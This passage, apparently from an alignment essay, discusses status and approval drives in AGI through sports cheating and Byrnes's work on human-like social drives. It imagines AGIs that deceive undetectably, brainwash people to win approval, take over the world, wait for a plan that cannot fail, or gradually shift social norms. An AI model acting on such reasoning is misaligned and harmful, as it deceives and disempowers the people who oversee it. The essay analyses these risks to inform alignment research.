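These experiments don't show whether self-play makes a model want to beat others outside the game. Playing poker could make a model better at mathematics, more competitive, or both. One test would be to offer models the point-splitting choices from *neuralFOMO* before and after self-play, and see whether they become more willing to give up points to stay ahead.

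### Doping and match-fixing

Sport is probably the most successful kind of arena people have built for their rivalry, but athletes aren't limited to the actions in the rulebook. Ben Johnson won the 100 meters at the 1988 Olympics and lost his gold medal days later, after a drug test found a steroid. An ordinary phone can run a chess program stronger than any human, so organizers search players for electronic devices they could use to cheat.

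Doping moves the rivalry between athletes from the stadium to laboratories and training camps, months before the race. Sports authorities have responded by monitoring athletes beyond competitions, for example by testing them at home and out of season. But they can't define the contest so that nothing outside it affects the result, as AlphaZero's programmers did.

Match-fixing brings outside interests into the arena. Baseball banned eight members of the Chicago White Sox for life over a scheme to lose the 1919 World Series for gamblers' money. AlphaZero could never throw a game for money, because its training rewards only the result of the game. Clara could, if the bribe were larger than the prize. An AGI with goals outside its arena would be in Clara's position, so the organizers might see less rivalry than they expected.

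Sport also gives some support to containment. Plenty of competitors who hate losing never take drugs or bribes, and many rivals get along well after the match. Rules, tests and the fear of disgrace work reasonably well when officials understand the cheating methods and a ban would hurt. A superhuman AGI might use methods that no official could recognize. Disgrace would hurt it only if it cared what people think, so a status drive could even help keep it honest, as long as people could find out what it had done.

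### Changing the audience

That condition matters because an agent that wants admiration can get it without earning it. The language models trained to win votes learned to embellish. People do too, but they are limited partly by how hard it is to fool others for long, whereas a superhuman agent might find it easier to change its critics than to satisfy them.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a ruthless AGI whose only goal is for people to be pleased with its answers. If it cares about their short-term reaction, it will try to be convincing, whether or not it is correct. Byrnes thinks the result is worse if it cares about the long term, because taking over the world and brainwashing people would please them more reliably than giving good answers.

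Manufactured admiration might not satisfy an agent that wanted status. Under Anderson and colleagues' definition, status requires voluntary deference, which brainwashed admirers can't give. A singer who learned that her manager had paid the crowd to cheer would probably enjoy the cheering less. But Approval Reward, as Byrnes describes it, responds to how pleased people seem, and brainwashed people could seem very pleased. An AGI might learn to care whether admiration is voluntary, or to avoid thinking about it.

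In Byrnes's theory, how much we want someone's approval depends on how high-stakes it feels to deal with them, which suggests another danger. Dealing with any human might feel as low-stakes to a superhuman AGI as dealing with an adoring four-year-old did to Byrnes's son. The AGI would then have little reason to behave well to earn our admiration, though it would also have little reason to brainwash us for it.

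Byrnes's imaginary pessimist and optimist argue about whether good behavior can survive such a difference in power. The pessimist, who warned about brainwashed admirers, points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. This keeps him honest because he really might be caught. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody had any realistic chance of exposing, so it would never imagine being caught. The pessimist concludes that approval can produce cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, but won't make a superintelligence nice to humans.

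The optimist thinks this misdescribes the shame. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is sure he's right, even if they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes cares about living up to his image of himself as honest and correct, which he can fail to do in private too. The optimist also points out that fear of exposure isn't niceness, since an AGI held back only by that fear would wait until it had a plan that couldn't fail.

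The pessimist doubts that pride can last unless real approval and a real risk of exposure renew it, because people start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, who the optimist thinks stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. If people do need occasional reminders, perhaps programmers could find the mechanism responsible and build an AGI that doesn't need them. The pessimist thinks the need is too fundamental to remove, because gut reactions that keep updating will drift unless something real corrects them.

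Lee is weak evidence for the optimist. He is one example, the optimist admits his power wasn't absolute, and he couldn't rewrite his citizens' brains. The point about public disagreement is better, because it shows that a person's pride can conflict with other people's approval. But it doesn't show how long the pride would last if nobody else's opinion mattered.

An AGI could also change its audience slowly. The pessimist imagines one that wants to follow social norms but also wants something they forbid. Without planning to, it might shift the norms a little at a time until they allowed what it wanted. An admiration-seeker could shift people's standards in the same way, until people admired whatever it found easiest. The optimist replies that an AGI with foresight and real pride in its virtues would notice and object to this pattern. Byrnes thinks the problem isn't hopeless in principle,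 but programmers could still get the balance between the two motives wrong.

Byrnes thinks whether an AGI's pride could survive such a difference in power would depend on how the AGI came to have it. Boris might take pride in his endgames because the players he admires care about endgames, which Byrnes calls the "person-first" path. Or he might love endgames first, come to admire others who love them, and then take pride in being that sort of player, which Byrnes calls "desire-first." He expects the person-first path to give an AGI something like an ordinary status drive, so that it would happily lie and cheat for approval.

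Byrnes prefers the desire-first path. Programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AGI and understanding delightful, in the hope that it would come to admire clear and honest thinkers and take pride in being one. Such an AGI would have less use for a brainwashed audience, because their praise wouldn't make a muddled argument clear. Byrnes would still give it some desire for real people's approval, since it is supposed to share its insights with them. He is unsure how the desire-first path works even in humans, and he says the plan seems so convoluted that he would never have thought of it without the human example.
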